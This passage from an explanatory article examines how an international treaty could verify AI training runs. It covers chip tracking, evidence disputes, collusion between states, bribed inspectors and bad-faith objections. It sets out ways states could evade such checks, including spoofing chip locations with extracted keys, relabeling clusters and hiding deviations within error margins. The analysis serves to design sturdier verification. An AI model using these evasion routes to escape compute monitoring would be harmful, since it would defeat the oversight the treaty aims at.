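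MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than buildings, because many data centres train no AI and only a few companies can make advanced chips. According to Shavit, fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips in 2023, so inspectors could count each factory's output and hold responsible whoever last had a missing chip. But hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use by then, many without the security features his design needs. Chips could also report their own location, but a well-resourced state could extract a chip's secret key and use it to send false locations.

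Exemptions create another gap. Universities and climate researchers use the same chips, and Shavit expects that some of those chips will have to run without snapshots until inspectors can reliably tell such work from training. A government that colludes with its companies could label a training cluster as a climate project.

### Proving an alarm without revealing secrets

An inspector who finds a violation has to convince other countries, but the evidence may contain a valuable model, customer data or military information. Sealed recomputation protects these secrets by releasing only a short result. But if the verifier's computer reports a violation and the trainer's reports none, outsiders cannot tell which rival is right.

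The two sides could narrow the dispute to one small operation, as Verde's referee does, and publish only that operation. This would prove an arithmetic mismatch while revealing very little of the model. It would not settle whether a run broke a rule about its purpose, such as a ban on training for cyberattacks, because someone would have to look at the data to judge the purpose. The zero-knowledge proofs described earlier could confirm some facts about the data without revealing it, if they become fast enough.

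A mismatch may also come from a software fault or a damaged memory chip. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to catalogue common faults before the treaty takes effect and to agree on steps for revealing more evidence as suspicion grows. Without such steps, a cheating state could keep its deviations within the usual range of errors, or cause false alarms until the inspectors start ignoring them.

Negotiators faced similar problems when they tried to ban all nuclear tests in 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and inspections to settle the matter would have created opportunities for spying, according to War on the Rocks, a foreign policy and defence magazine. The two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Each side's number was a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept. The treaty they signed did not ban underground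 tests.

### When both states want to cheat

The defence against collusion depends on the rival losing more from a violation than the trainer's state can offer it. If the trainer's state gains more from breaking the rule than the rival loses, the two can make a deal that benefits both. For example, if a secret training run benefits the trainer's state by 10 and harms the rival by 6, any compensation worth between 6 and 10 leaves both better off. The compensation could be a trade concession, or silence about a violation by the rival.

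If both states run a secret project on these terms, each gains 10 and loses 6. Each also holds evidence against the other, so neither can report the deal without exposing its own violation. Their inspectors sign every certificate and the two sets of computers in the auditing room always agree, so the records look the same as those of two honest states. Other countries bear the danger the treaty was supposed to prevent.

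The rewards for reporting in Dong and colleagues' contracts would be difficult to use here, because they need a client that holds both parties' deposits and an arbiter that can confiscate them. No court has that power over two major states. A better safeguard is to include verifiers that the deal would harm, such as other countries or an international agency, and to give them their own taps and samples. They help only if they can inspect without the two states' permission and don't depend on either for money or protection.

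### When someone buys the inspectors

A state can have every reason to oppose cheating and still employ inspectors who take bribes. The trainer then has to compensate a few people for the risk to their careers and freedom, not a whole country for the danger to its security. In the worked example, if half of the 771 inspections go to people who overlook what they find, the chance of detection falls from 90% to

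1 − 0.1^0.5 ≈ 68%

An official who leaks the list of chips to be inspected does more damage, because the chance of detection then falls to nearly zero. Selecting the chips with a public random value drawn late, as in OVIG, would prevent this because there would be no list to leak.

The treaty could also require approval from every party, each with its own inspectors and samples. This applies the one-honest assumption to states, but it lets any team block honest work by mistake.

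The table assumes a 10% chance that the trainer has corrupted any given foreign team, that honest teams always detect a violation, and that each honest team wrongly objects to 5% of good runs. It also treats the teams as independent, and the false-alarm columns assume that every team is honest.

| Foreign teams | Bad run passes, all must approve | Bad run passes, majority rule | Good run blocked, all must approve | Good run blocked, majority rule |
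|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.8% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.9% | 23% | 0.1% |

Rivals may also raise objections in bad faith. A state that is behind in AI can gain months by blocking a competitor's run, and it may learn about the competitor's systems from each investigation. Because the two states have opposed interests, its inspectors are hard to bribe, but their alarms are also hard to believe. If the competitor retaliates with objections of its own, neither side will be able to train anything, and both may leave the treaty.

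The parties could reduce this risk by letting an objection trigger a recomputation but not an automatic ban. Each state could have a limited number of challenges a year and lose some of them if the recomputation finds nothing wrong. Too few challenges would let a patient cheater wait until its rival had used them up. The parties still need a way to decide disputed results. A vote would let a coalition overrule the one state whose inspectors were honest, and a unanimity rule would let the accused state block a verdict against itself.
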